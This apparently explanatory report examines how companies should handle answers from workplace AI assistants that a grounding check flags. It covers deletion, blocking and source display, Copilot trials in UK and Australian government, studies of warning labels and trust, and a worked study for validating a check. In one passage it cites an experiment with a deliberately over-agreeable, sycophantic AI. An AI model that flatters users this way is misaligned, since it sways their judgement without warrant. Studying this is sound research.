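The random deletions improve the score by 27 points without any knowledge of which claims are wrong. A fairer experiment would compare each repair with the same number of random deletions and credit it only with any additional improvement. The Leiden study made no such comparison, but it notes that measuring only grounding "rewards a system for saying less".

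The share of text kept does not correct for this, because it counts characters regardless of whether the text is useful. For example, the irrelevant sentence about the menu counted as kept text. Nobody asked readers whether the repaired answers were complete, clear or helpful, so the study cannot show whether keeping more text by rewriting was worth the extra errors.

Asking a model which version is better would be a poor substitute, because its choice can depend far more on the order of the texts than on their content. *VERITYGATE* (2026) presents a test of explanations that language models write for decisions by other software, such as loan risk assessments. In one part, a leading model chose the better text from each of a set of pairs, with the order balanced so that neither side had an advantage. It chose the first text 83% of the time and never declared a tie.

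### What a deletion does to a procedure

A missing sentence does more harm in a procedure than in a restaurant description, because each step in a procedure prepares for the next. In one of the Leiden examples, an answer about changing a computer's settings told the reader to scroll to the "Default browser" section, which the source called "Web browser". Deletion removed the whole step, although the reader needed it and only the section's name was wrong. Rewriting kept the step and corrected the name.

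Deleting an unsupported step can make an answer less safe than it was with the error. Suppose the assistant explains how to move sign-in codes to a new phone and tells the employee to test the phone by opening her email before she removes the old one. The IT procedure says to test it by signing in, so the check correctly flags the email test as unsupported and the software deletes it. The remaining steps all match the source, but the employee now removes the old phone without testing the new one. If the new phone does not work, she is locked out.

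Deleting an exception can reverse a policy for the people it covers. Suppose an assistant correctly tells an employee that she may work abroad for up to 20 days a year, except in countries on a restricted list. If the search found the general rule but missed the page with the list, the check flags the exception as unsupported and the software deletes it. The employee could then conclude from the answer that she may work in a country where the company forbids it.

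In both cases the edited answer would pass a second claim-by-claim check, because every remaining statement has support. The Leiden software's test for new numbers, dates and names would not help either, because deleting text does not introduce any.

Most repairs would work badly on the leave answer from the first section. It said ten days' leave was available with a manager's approval, cited a fabricated section and included an invented portal step, but it gave the right deadline.

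| Action | What the employee reads | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every unsupported claim | The deadline is 30 November. | She does not learn the limit or what to do by then |
| Correct the limit and delete the rest | You can carry over up to five days. The deadline is 30 November. | She knows the limit but does not send the written request |
| Show the source passage | Up to five days, if you write to the HR service desk by 30 November | She can keep her leave |
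| Block the answer | A preset message | She has to ask HR |

The second row is the worst of these. It looks complete and contains no false statement, so the employee has no reason to look further.

Automatic deletion is reasonable for text that stands alone, such as a greeting or an aside about what other companies do, but too risky for a step, a condition, an exception or a warning. If one of those fails the check, the software should restore the wording from the source or withhold the whole answer. After any edit, it should use the step alignment described earlier to compare the new version with the full procedure and find what is missing. It should also log the original answer, because silent corrections would hide from the company how often its assistant is wrong.

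### A wrong answer against no answer

Blocking avoids the risk of a bad edit but sends the employee elsewhere. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and what a mistake would cost. Showing the answer has an expected cost of:

chance that the answer is wrong × average cost of a wrong answer

Blocking costs the employee the time she needs to find out some other way, whether or not the answer was wrong. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

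chance that the answer is wrong > cost of no answer / average cost of a wrong answer

The chance that a flagged answer is wrong equals the check's precision. The table uses invented but plausible figures for minutes lost. A wrong answer to the leave question might lead to the loss of five working days, or 2,400 minutes, but perhaps only one wrong answer in ten does, so the average loss is 240 minutes.

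| Question | Cost of no answer | Average cost of a wrong answer | Block if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which floor is the meeting room on? | 10 | 5 | Never |
| How do I add a printer? | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| How do I move my sign-in codes? | 20 | 120 | 17% |
| How much leave can I carry over? | 10 | 240 | 4% |

In the first section's example, 5% of answers were wrong and about 30% of the check's flags were correct. With that check, the company should block flagged answers about leave and sign-in codes but show flagged answers about printers and meeting rooms, perhaps with a warning. About 1.2% of unflagged answers are wrong, which is low enough to show them for all four topics.

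If the check's precision were only 13%, roughly the estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, blocking answers about sign-in codes would take more time than it saved, but blocking answers about leave would still be worthwhile.

A single cut-off for the whole assistant is the simplest way to set up a commercial check, but it cannot reflect these differences. The company can instead set Amazon's service to report only and have its own software choose an action by topic. Minutes are also a poor measure of some harms, such as deleted customer data or a broken employment law. Where such harms are possible, the company should decide in advance that any flag stops the answer.

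These sums apply only if an employee whose answer is blocked asks someone who knows. She might instead guess or ask a public chatbot without access to the company's policies. The harm from giving no answer then includes her resulting mistakes, so a helpful refusal is worth more.

### Refusals, warnings and source text

Blocking and abstaining both withhold the answer, but an assistant that abstains can give the employee more information. Amazon's block shows a message the company wrote in advance. An assistant that abstains can explain what it could not confirm and pass the question to the right team, for example: "The leave policy does not mention a manager's approval. I have sent your question to the HR service desk." This saves the employee time compared with a bare refusal, and the team learns which questions its documents do not answer.

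Abstention works best when the documents don't cover the question. If the source plainly contradicts the answer, as it does on the leave limit, it already contains the right rule, and there is no benefit in withholding it.

A visible warning keeps the answer available, but it protects only employees who act on it. The flagged leave answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, and an employee who relies on a wrong answer loses 240 minutes on average, so somebody who ignores the warning loses an expected 72 minutes. If verifying the answer means asking HR, which takes 10 minutes, a warning can't save more time than a block, because at best everybody acts on it and spends the same 10 minutes they would have spent under a block.

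Putting the source passage beside the answer changes that. If reading it takes 2 minutes and reliably exposes any error, the warning loses less time on average than a block once about 89% of employees read the passage. For the printer, the same warning would be worthwhile even if only half of them read it, since the expected time lost would fall from 9 minutes to 5.5. A specific warning should also work better than a general one that applies equally to every answer, such as "AI answers may contain errors." For example, "The policy says five days, not ten" gives the employee the correct rule.

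Showing only the source text removes the model's wording, including any invented steps or altered limits. For a short rule such as the leave policy, this is often the best response to a flag, because the employee loses almost nothing if the flag was a false alarm. It also suits procedures, as long as the software shows the whole procedure with its warnings and not just the extract the search returned.

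The passage still has to be the right one, and a flag makes that less certain because a common cause of unsupported claims is that the search missed the relevant document. On the figures above, reading the passage takes 2 minutes, compared with 10 lost to blocking, so showing it is better only if the chance that it misleads her is below about 3%. The software should confirm that the document is in force, applies to the employee and addresses her question, and should include any exceptions from elsewhere in the policy. If it cannot, it should refer her to a person.

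Replacing a flagged answer with source text is least useful when the answer depends on several documents. An employee who asks whether she can carry over leave after moving from Ireland to Germany in September may need two leave policies and a transfer agreement. Three extracts would leave her to work out how they fit together, which is what she needed help with. If the check flags the assistant's attempt to combine them, HR should answer her question.

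## What employees notice: the UK trade department's Copilot trial

Employees see a warning on some wrong answers, but not on those the check misses. Workplace trials record the errors that staff say they noticed. Controlled experiments show how warnings affect readers' accuracy and their trust in an answer.

### False information in the diaries

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot from October to December 2024. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. It asked everyone to keep a diary of their use for one week, usually in mid-November. The evaluators analysed 300 diaries, 82% of them from volunteers.

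One question asked whether people had ever "encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact" while using Copilot.

| Answer | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|
| Yes | 22% |
| No | 43% |
| Unsure | 11% |
| Did not answer | 22% |
| Had not used Copilot | 3% |

Few of these people used Copilot to look up rules. Of the 1,424 uses in the diaries, 234 were for meeting notes, 167 were for emails and only 57 were searches for existing information. Interviewees who used Copilot for little more than improving the tone of their own emails rarely saw errors. Staff who mainly asked about policies would have given it more chances to invent something.

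### How much people checked

In their diaries, employees also compared the time they spent checking Copilot's work with the time they would have spent without it. Checking took less time for 51% of emails and 48% of meeting notes. It took more time for 30% of slide presentations and 29% of code reviews. A shorter check could mean that the output was easier to check or that the employee checked it less carefully. The published figures also combine unchecked outputs with tasks for which the comparison made no sense, so they do not show how much work went unchecked.

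Some interviewees said they might not review an output thoroughly if they were not going to share it. That would apply to most questions about leave, expenses and benefits, since employees usually ask them on their own behalf.

The evaluators also observed 11 people doing set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and scored the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users' summaries scored 4 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.5 for the others. Their data analysis in Excel scored 1.5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7 for the others. Yet in the diaries, people were satisfied with at least 74% of their data-analysis uses. Each accuracy score comes from only two or three people, so this is only weak evidence that users can be satisfied with inaccurate work. None of the tasks involved looking up a policy, and Microsoft has changed the product since.

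### Why 22% is not an error rate

An employee reports an error only if she receives one and recognizes it. If every answer carries the same risk, the share of people who report at least one error is:

1 − (1 − error rate × share of errors recognized)^number of answers

Among the trade department's respondents who had used Copilot and answered the question, 29% reported getting false information from it. Microsoft's usage data recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per person over the whole trial, so a typical user may have seen about 40 outputs by the diary week. Given those figures, very different assistants could have produced the same survey result.

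| True error rate | Share of errors that users would have recognized |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | All of them |
| 5% | About one in six |
| 20% | About one in 23 |

The calculation is rough because some people used Copilot far more than others, and many outputs contained no factual claims. A survey of this kind also cannot separate how often the assistant makes errors from how often employees notice them. A fall in reports could mean that the assistant had improved or that its errors had become more convincing.

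Invented policies are especially hard to recognize. A British civil servant can easily spot an irrelevant search result or an American spelling, but a plausible rule about a manager's approval looks like any other company rule. An employee who asks about a rule because she doesn't know it has nothing to compare the answer with. Cursor's customers, for example, believed an invented one-device limit until the company denied it.

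A larger trial at the Department for Work and Pensions shows the same problem. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 of the 3,549 staff who had licences between October 2024 and March 2025. Of those surveyed, 85% rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. Interviews suggested that users were often confident because they already knew the material, since people who had attended a meeting could tell whether the notes were right. They were more cautious about unfamiliar or complex material. The 85% therefore reflects the outputs that users were best able to judge, and it can't be compared directly with the trade department's 22%.

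Missing information is also easy to overlook. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people read a model's reasoning, found a low detection rate for omissions. It also found that people kept trusting a model when they missed flaws in its reasoning. An employee who isn't told that she has to write to the HR service desk would not know there was an error to report until she lost her leave.

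Colleagues may not catch the error either. In the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), 61% of managers surveyed could not confidently identify Copilot's outputs. Once an employee copies an invented rule into an email, readers may assume she knows it from experience.

### Highlighting doubtful sentences

The experiment closest to a workplace assistant used fictional internal company documents on subjects such as information security and financial management. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write answers from these documents and planted errors in many of the answers. Twelve people, some employed by the researchers' organization, then answered three multiple-choice questions about each topic. They had five minutes and could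 open the source documents.

| What readers saw | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a short explanation | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting helped, but the differences among them could be due to chance. The questions tested whether people found the right information, so the scores do not directly measure how many errors people detected.

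The highlights were also unusually accurate. GPT-5 flagged all 104 sentences with planted errors and wrongly flagged only 19 of 501 correct ones. It had also generated the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find. Even with these highlights, people got about one question in eight wrong.

Participants ranked the version with explanations as the most useful, although it did not improve their scores. They opened the source documents about 9 times per 20 answers with explanations, compared with 12 with colours alone. That difference is uncertain, but some participants said the explanations saved them effort or let them answer immediately. If an explanation is wrong, a reader who relies on it instead of the source will miss the error. A company that chose its warnings based on staff preference would have picked the explanations without learning whether they helped.

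Kamei and colleagues then reversed the labels on half of a further 20 answers. People answered 78.6% of the questions correctly with reversed labels and 90.0% with correct ones. The lower score is about the same as the score without highlights. This round always came last and the two halves used different questions, so fatigue or harder questions may explain part of the gap. The round also does not separate the effect of false warnings from that of missing ones.

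A smaller set of better-organized warnings may make checking easier. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested software that ranks doubtful passages, explains the concern and suggests what to do. Eighteen people checked long answers more efficiently, and reported less effort, with this software than with confidence cues alone. The study did not test how people did without any warnings.

### Trust can rise without better detection

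IBM researchers Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments in *Highlight All the Phrases*. In the first, 104 IBM employees in 20 countries saw an answer about Beyoncé's film roles next to a source text. About half of the answer was wrong, and colours or numbers showed how well each part matched the source.

These scores made people trust the system more, and colouring every phrase made the answer seem easier to check. The researchers asked for ratings but did not count the errors people found. They also prepared the scores by hand, so the experiment could not show how people react to a detector's mistakes.

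Higher trust may be justified here, because people rated the system that produced the answer, and a system that marks its own errors may deserve more trust than one that leaves them unmarked. An earlier paper from the IBM group, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), reports that after seeing the scores, people who had at first thought the answer accurate trusted the system less, while those who had thought it inaccurate trusted it more.

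Hiding doubtful text has a more worrying effect. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, showed 148 people answers with the doubtful parts highlighted, removed or made vaguer. People trusted the system more when it removed or blurred those parts than when it highlighted them, and they thought the answers were just as good. Human annotators had identified the false statements, so the deletions were mostly justified. But if a faulty check deleted a necessary step, people could trust the system just as much, because they would not see what had been removed.

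In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults, using Google's AI-written search summaries on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Reference links increased trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid. Highlighting the AI's confidence reduced trust, whether that confidence was high or low. An employee could therefore accept a bad answer because of a fabricated reference, or reject a sound one because of a false warning.

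*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which sources reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers, while explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect ones. Sources probably help more when people use them than when they merely see that a source exists, which is a reason to show the relevant passage beside the answer instead of only a link.

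General warnings appear to be less effective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with an AI system designed to be overly agreeable. A permanent banner saying only that it was an AI had no significant effect on how they saw the system. More explicit warnings made it seem less objective but had little effect on its influence over them. Personal advice is very different from company policy, but the result is a reason to doubt that a permanent notice about possible errors would protect employees.

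None of these experiments tested employees on their own company's policies. IBM's staff read about films, and the internal documents in the experiment by Kamei and colleagues were fictional. Employees who know their workplace might spot an implausible rule sooner, or they might trust its official assistant more than an assistant provided by a stranger.

### When no flag looks like approval

A check could make employees less careful with the answers it does not flag. Misinformation researchers call this the "implied truth effect". *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) explains that people who see warning labels on some posts may trust unlabelled posts more because they assume those posts have passed a fact check.

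Labels on AI-generated images have had a similar effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labelling made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Whether employees react the same way to an unflagged answer from a workplace assistant is an open question that a trial inside a company could test.

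A check can reduce errors even if employees completely trust the answers it doesn't flag. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and employees catch 20 of those errors on their own, so 30 get through. The company then adds a check with 80% recall, which flags 40 of the 50 errors. If employees act on every flag but stop checking everything else, 10 errors get through. The check would let more errors through only if employees had previously caught more than 40.

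If employees become less careful, they will miss more of the errors that the check can't detect, such as a missing step or an outdated policy. For example, they might have caught a third of these errors by reading the source and now catch none. A green tick or the word "verified" would therefore be misleading. A label such as "Matches the leave policy dated 1 March; may not include every condition" is narrower and gives the employee a reason to open the document.

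### Who bears the consequences

In the leave example, the employee is the first to lose out when she misses the deadline. If she passes a wrong rule on to a colleague or customer, her employer may also hold her responsible. In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees, 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026). Of the 1,500 heads of HR also surveyed, 41% thought many employees might not feel safe challenging or overriding AI outputs.

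Vanessa Lapointe, a partner at the Canadian law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, told the publication that employers should treat AI like any other work tool. She considers discipline appropriate if an employee ignores training and company rules, copies a fabricated statement without reviewing it, and causes serious harm. She distinguished this from a mistake that occurs even though the employee followed the rules, used her judgement and double-checked the information. The employer should investigate before deciding, and should already have a policy on approved tools and human review.

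That approach best fits the known cases in which checking was part of the job. In *U.S. v. Farris*, the court criticized the lawyer whose brief contained false quotations, although an AI tool had produced the brief. A lawyer can open the cited case and has a professional duty to do so. An employee who asks her company's assistant about its leave policy is in a different position, because her employer supplied both the assistant and the policy. Lapointe's comments do not specifically address that situation.

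Government employers have tended to make users responsible for AI outputs. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) recommends guidelines requiring staff to "own" anything they create with AI. Most users in the Department for Work and Pensions trial already felt responsible for the final product. But the Digital Transformation Agency found that uncertainty about who was accountable discouraged some staff from using Copilot.

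It is reasonable to hold an employee responsible for a draft report she writes, since she can edit it and check its facts. It is less reasonable to hold her responsible for a policy statement if she can't open the source, or if the assistant left out a condition she had no reason to suspect. A company that expects her to verify such answers has to give her the governing document or a person to ask, and time to do so. It should also keep a record of the answer, the source passages and any warning she saw. Otherwise, she may be unable to show that she followed the assistant's answer, and the company may be unable to show that it warned her.

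## Evidence that would validate the flags: a worked study in one company

A company that records each answer, its source passages and any flag can use those records to test whether the flags are right. The company, figures and results in the study below are invented except where the text names a source. The company's assistant answers 20,000 questions a month about HR, IT and expenses. The company has bought a grounding check and must decide whether to show its flags to employees.

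It can gather four kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Whether the check works at all, and how it compares with others on the same data | How it handles this company's documents and errors |
| Planted errors in company answers | Which kinds of error the check cannot detect | How often those errors occur, and how convincing real ones are |
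| Silent run on real questions, with human review | Recall, precision and false-positive rate in ordinary use | What employees do when they see a flag |
| Randomised comparison of employees | Whether flags reduce wrong actions | Whether the result lasts once the assistant or the policies change |

Each test costs more than the one before, so a check that does badly early on can be dropped cheaply.

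### Why benchmark precision does not transfer

As the first section showed, the Leiden detector's precision of 80.8% on RAGTruth would fall to about 29% if only 5% of answers were wrong and its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same. The table gives the counts for 1,000 answers from RAGTruth and 1,000 from the company.

| | Wrong answers | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
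| RAGTruth | 349 | 274 | 65 | 81% |
| The company | 50 | 39 | 95 | 29% |

A buyer should ask a vendor for four counts (correct flags, false flags, missed errors and sound answers left unflagged) and recalculate precision using the error rate in its own assistant's answers.

That calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, which they may not. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted false statements in reviews of scientific papers and trained a detector to find them. On planted errors from a different conference, the detector had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%. Two experts then read 1,161 real reviews without seeing any detector's verdict and found false statements in 20 of them, a base rate of 1.7%. The detector flagged all 20 but also 252 sound reviews, so its precision was 7%.

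The base rate explains most of that fall. The results on planted errors imply a false-positive rate of about 13%, which would give a precision of about 10% at a base rate of 1.7%. The rest came from a rise in the false-positive rate to 22% on real reviews. A company can calculate the effect of the base rate in advance, but it has to test real answers to find out whether the false-positive rate changes.

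Precision can be high even when the base rate is low. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, found 17 of the 20 faulty reviews and wrongly flagged only 3 sound ones, for a precision of 85%. Because only 20 reviews were faulty, its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

Scores from different benchmarks are also hard to compare. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) shows that one highlighted phrase can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks characters, words, names or whole sentences. On some benchmarks, as with HaluBench, a detector can identify false answers from their wording alone. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that a simple comparison of wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval.

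Public benchmarks are still useful for rejecting weak checks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning a detector on one dataset, testing it on another and comparing it with a naive classifier. If a check predicts hallucinations in unfamiliar data no better than answer length does, it is not worth testing further.

### Planting errors in the company's own answers

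For the second test, reviewers pick 360 real answers that they have confirmed to be sound. They make a faulty copy of each, using one of six changes for every 60 answers:

- citing a document that does not exist
- citing a real document that says something else
- changing a limit or date
- dropping a condition
- adding a step
- removing a step.

The check then judges the originals and the faulty copies.

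Sixty answers per change are enough to reveal an error that the check rarely or never catches. If it catches none of the 60 missing steps, its true recall for that error is at most about 6%. Sixty answers are too few for a narrow estimate of recall, since catching 48 of 60 is consistent with a true recall of anywhere from 68% to 89%. The test cannot measure precision in use, because the company decided how many answers would be wrong.

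If a language model inserts the errors, the check may respond to that model's style instead of the errors. One precaution is to have the same model reword the correct originals without changing their meaning.

Another method produces errors in the assistant's own style. Belikova and Rykov call a benchmark "semi-natural" if its makers create conditions in which a model is likely to make mistakes, then record what it writes. In PsiloQA, one such benchmark, the model had to answer questions without the text it needed. The company could remove the leave policy from the search results and ask the assistant how much leave an employee can carry over. Some of the answers will probably contain invented rules, which reviewers can label. This test covers only errors caused by missing documents, so the company would need a different one for outdated policies.

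### A month of silent flags

In a silent run, the check runs on every real answer and records the result, but employees see no flags. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this with a check that blocks requests and answers outside an assistant's job. New rules first run in "shadow mode" on a sample of live traffic, without affecting what users see. Uber's check does not compare answers with source passages, but the same procedure would work for a check that does.

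Suppose 5% of the company's answers are unsupported, and the check has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. The true counts after a month are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sound | 1,900 | 17,100 | 19,000 |
| Total | 2,700 | 17,300 | 20,000 |

The company can see only the bottom row, which shows that the check flagged 13.5% of answers. To estimate the rest of the table, it needs people to read some of the answers. It draws 300 flagged and 300 unflagged answers at random, mixes them and hides the check's verdicts from the reviewers. The reviewers find 89 unsupported answers among the flagged ones and 3 among the unflagged ones.

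Precision is therefore 89 out of 300, or 29.7%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 35%. Among the unflagged answers, 1% are wrong, with an interval of 0.2% to 2.9%. Recall has to combine the two groups according to their share of all answers:

recall = (flagged share × precision) / (flagged share × precision + unflagged share × error rate among unflagged answers)

With these figures, recall is (13.5% × 29.7%) / (13.5% × 29.7% + 86.5% × 1%), or about 82%. At the low end of the interval, where 0.2% of the unflagged answers are wrong, recall is about 96%. At the high end, where 2.9% are wrong, it is about 62%. So even with precision held at its estimate, the check could be missing anywhere from one error in 25 to nearly two in five.

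The false-positive rate is much more certain, at about 9% to 11%, because both groups contain many sound answers. The estimate of missed errors depends on just three answers.

Reviewers who read only flagged answers would find many errors, since nearly a third of those answers contain one, but they could measure only the flags' precision, not their recall.

If a reviewer finds an answer that could cause an employee to lose leave or get locked out of her account, the company should tell her straight away. Some questions will mention illness, pay or a dispute with a manager, so reviewers should see as little personal information as possible.

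### How many unflagged answers to read

The table shows how the estimate narrows if reviewers read more unflagged answers and 1% of them continue to be wrong.

| Unflagged answers read | Errors found | 95% interval for their error rate | Resulting range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% | 62% to 96% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 72% to 91% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.7% to 1.4% | 76% to 87% |
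| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 79% to 85% |

If two reviewers each spend five minutes on every answer, reading 300 answers would take 50 hours in total and reading 3,000 would take 500. For most companies, 1,000 answers is probably a reasonable compromise. The ranges still treat the estimated precision as exact, so they slightly understate the uncertainty for the larger samples.

A second check can direct reviewers to likely errors. At Uber, a stronger model evaluates production examples without access to the first check's verdict. People then review the cases where the two verdicts differ, plus a sample of those where they match.

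It is essential to sample the answers that both checks approved. Suppose a second check flags 1,000 of the company's 17,300 unflagged answers, and these include 140 of the 200 missed errors. Reviewers who read those 1,000 answers would find an error in about one of every seven, compared with one in 87 if they read unflagged answers at random. But the other 60 errors would be among the answers that both checks approved. If the company didn't sample those answers, it would estimate recall at 85% when it is actually 80%.

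### Who decides what counts as an error

Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the unflagged group. If they wrongly marked just 1% of the sound answers there as unsupported, they would add about three false errors to the three real ones. Estimated recall would fall from 82% to 70%, even though the check had not changed. Chen and colleagues also found that noisy labels make detectors perform worse.

Two reviewers should judge every answer separately, without seeing the check's verdict or each other's. If they disagree, the person responsible for the policy decides. That person should also review every error found in the unflagged group and a sample of the answers that both reviewers passed. Because a rule's wording may differ from what the policy owner intended, the owner should have to cite the wording that settles each case.

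The reviewers also need a clear definition of an error. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested this with 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. One person labelled every answer as factually correct or not, and a second person labelled 300 of them. Their agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. Seven model judges then labelled the same answers under different instructions.

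When told to flag anything that a short reference answer did not support, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the first person considered sound. When told to flag only contradictions and false details, it flagged 76 of them, but it missed 47 wrong answers instead of 4. Claude Opus 4.7's false flags fell much less, from 84 to 54.

Many of the extra flags were for true details that the reference answer did not mention. A grounding check should flag such details, so the first instruction is closer to what the company needs. But if the reviewers use a different definition from the check, they may count correct flags on true but unsupported claims as false alarms.

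The form should include two questions: do the source passages support the answer, and is the answer right for this employee? If the answer is right but the passages don't support it, the search may have missed a document. If the passages support an answer that is wrong for the employee, the policy they come from may be outdated, which a grounding check cannot detect by itself.

### When the answer key is wrong

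Even an official answer key can contradict the policy. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks in which AI systems apply written rules to particular cases. In one case, an employer announces 25 redundancies without fully consulting the union or the staff. The question is whether not holding a consultation is acceptable, and the benchmark's answer is an unconditional "yes".

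Under the policy supplied with the question, employers should always consult, and redundancies without consultation "will almost certainly be unfair". A sound grounding check would flag the answer "yes", but a test that relied on the answer key would count that flag as a false alarm.

Xiao and Cai did not change the answer to "no". The employer had not held a *full* consultation, which leaves open whether it held a partial one and whether that would be enough. The rules for large redundancies also depend on dates and workplaces that are missing from the case. Reviewers in the company need a similar option, "the policy does not settle this". The company can calculate its results once with these answers counted as errors and once with them counted as sound, to see whether they affect the decision. It should also clarify the policy, because employees will have the same difficulty with it.

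The scoring software can be wrong too. One tax benchmark's scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as more than $25 million. After Xiao and Cai corrected this and a smaller fault, the number of accepted answers for each of three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. Running the answer key through the scorer is an easy precaution. The original scorer accepted only 92 of the key's 96 answers.

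Another benchmark excluded unanswered questions from its average. One model gave no usable answer to 53 of 285 questions, and counting those as failures cut its score from 58% to 47%. The company's study has a similar problem if the check times out. The employee would see no flag, so the company should count that answer as unflagged.

The audit does not show how common such faults are, because Xiao and Cai chose the benchmarks deliberately and the review was done with help from AI models but without subject experts. Some suspected errors also turned out to be correct on a closer reading, which is another reason to have the policy's owner settle disputes.

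### Separate results for references, policies and steps

One overall figure can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the month's 1,000 unsupported answers break down as follows.

| Main error | Unsupported answers | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| Policy statement | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Procedure step | 200 | 88 | 44% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The company could trust the check on references but not on procedures. It couldn't learn this from the overall recall of 80%, so each category needs its own sample. If reviewers read only 100 unflagged procedure answers and find one error, the true error rate could be from almost zero to 5.4%.

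When an answer contains more than one kind of error, the reviewers should record whether the flag pointed to each one. Otherwise, a check that detected only a dead link would also get credit for an invented step in the same answer.

### Why a block rate is not an error rate

Once flags are live, the share of answers that the check flags or blocks is the easiest figure to monitor. Pal and colleagues warn that this figure does not estimate how often the check raises false alarms or misses errors, since that requires answers with known or independently reviewed labels. Some blocks are also unrelated to an answer's content. For example, Uber's system rejects 2.1% of production prompts because they exceed its length limit.

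In the silent run, the check flagged 13.5% of answers, although only 5% were unsupported. If the flagged share later rises to 17%, the assistant may be making twice as many errors. But the same rise would occur if the assistant's error rate stayed at 5% and the check's false-positive rate increased from 10% to 13.7%. The two problems need different remedies, and the company can't tell from the flagged share alone which one it has.

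If the check itself has not changed, the company can correct the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that researchers developed for imperfect medical tests. In the terms used here, it is:

true error rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the silent run, that gives a true error rate of (13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%), or 5%. If 17% of answers were flagged, it would give 10%, so a rise of about a quarter in the flag rate would mean that the true error rate had doubled.

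The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the estimates of recall and the false-positive rate. The new error rate is about 13% if true recall is 62%, and about 8% if it is 96%. Small differences in the false-positive rate also matter because most answers are sound. If the company had measured that rate as 8% instead of 10%, the corrected error rate for the silent run would have been 7.6% instead of 5%.

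*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse to convert a maximum error rate into a maximum flag rate. If the company will accept an error rate of at most 2%, the check should flag no more than 10% + (80% − 10%) × 2%, or 11.4%, of answers. At a 5% error rate it would flag 13.5%, only about two points more, so small measurement errors can easily hide a breach.

The correction requires a set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also assumes a small set of human labels and a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten sound and ten faulty answers first, then choosing how many more of each to label based on which group adds more uncertainty. In this company, that means labelling mostly sound answers, because the false-positive rate affects the result most.

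Relying on the formula for the silent run itself would make poor use of human labels. The table shows how precisely the company could estimate its base rate after labelling 600 answers.

| Method | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|
| Use the labels of 600 random answers to correct the check's count | ±3.6 percentage points |
| Count the errors in 600 random answers | ±1.7 points |
| Read 300 flagged and 300 unflagged answers, then weight the results | ±1.2 points |

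The correction is useful later, when the check has been run on thousands of new answers that nobody has read. It allows for a change in the base rate, but assumes that recall and the false-positive rate have stayed the same.

### Fixing the thresholds before seeing the results

Before the silent run, the company should write down the score at which the check flags an answer and the results that would count as a pass. If it chooses the settings afterwards, it will tend to choose those that happened to do well on that sample.

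Picking the setting with the best score and reporting that score can substantially overstate how many errors the setting catches. Suppose ten settings all truly catch 80% of errors, and the company measures each on a different set of 60 errors. By luck alone, the best of them will appear to catch about 88%, on average. The company should choose a setting using one set of answers and measure it using another.

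Mulakkayala and colleagues followed part of this advice by fixing the threshold, instructions and main comparisons of their repair experiment before calculating the results. But the detector that selected the answers came from the best of five training runs. Three others scored almost as well, and one produced no usable output. A company that trains its own detector should report all the runs and test the exact version it plans to use.

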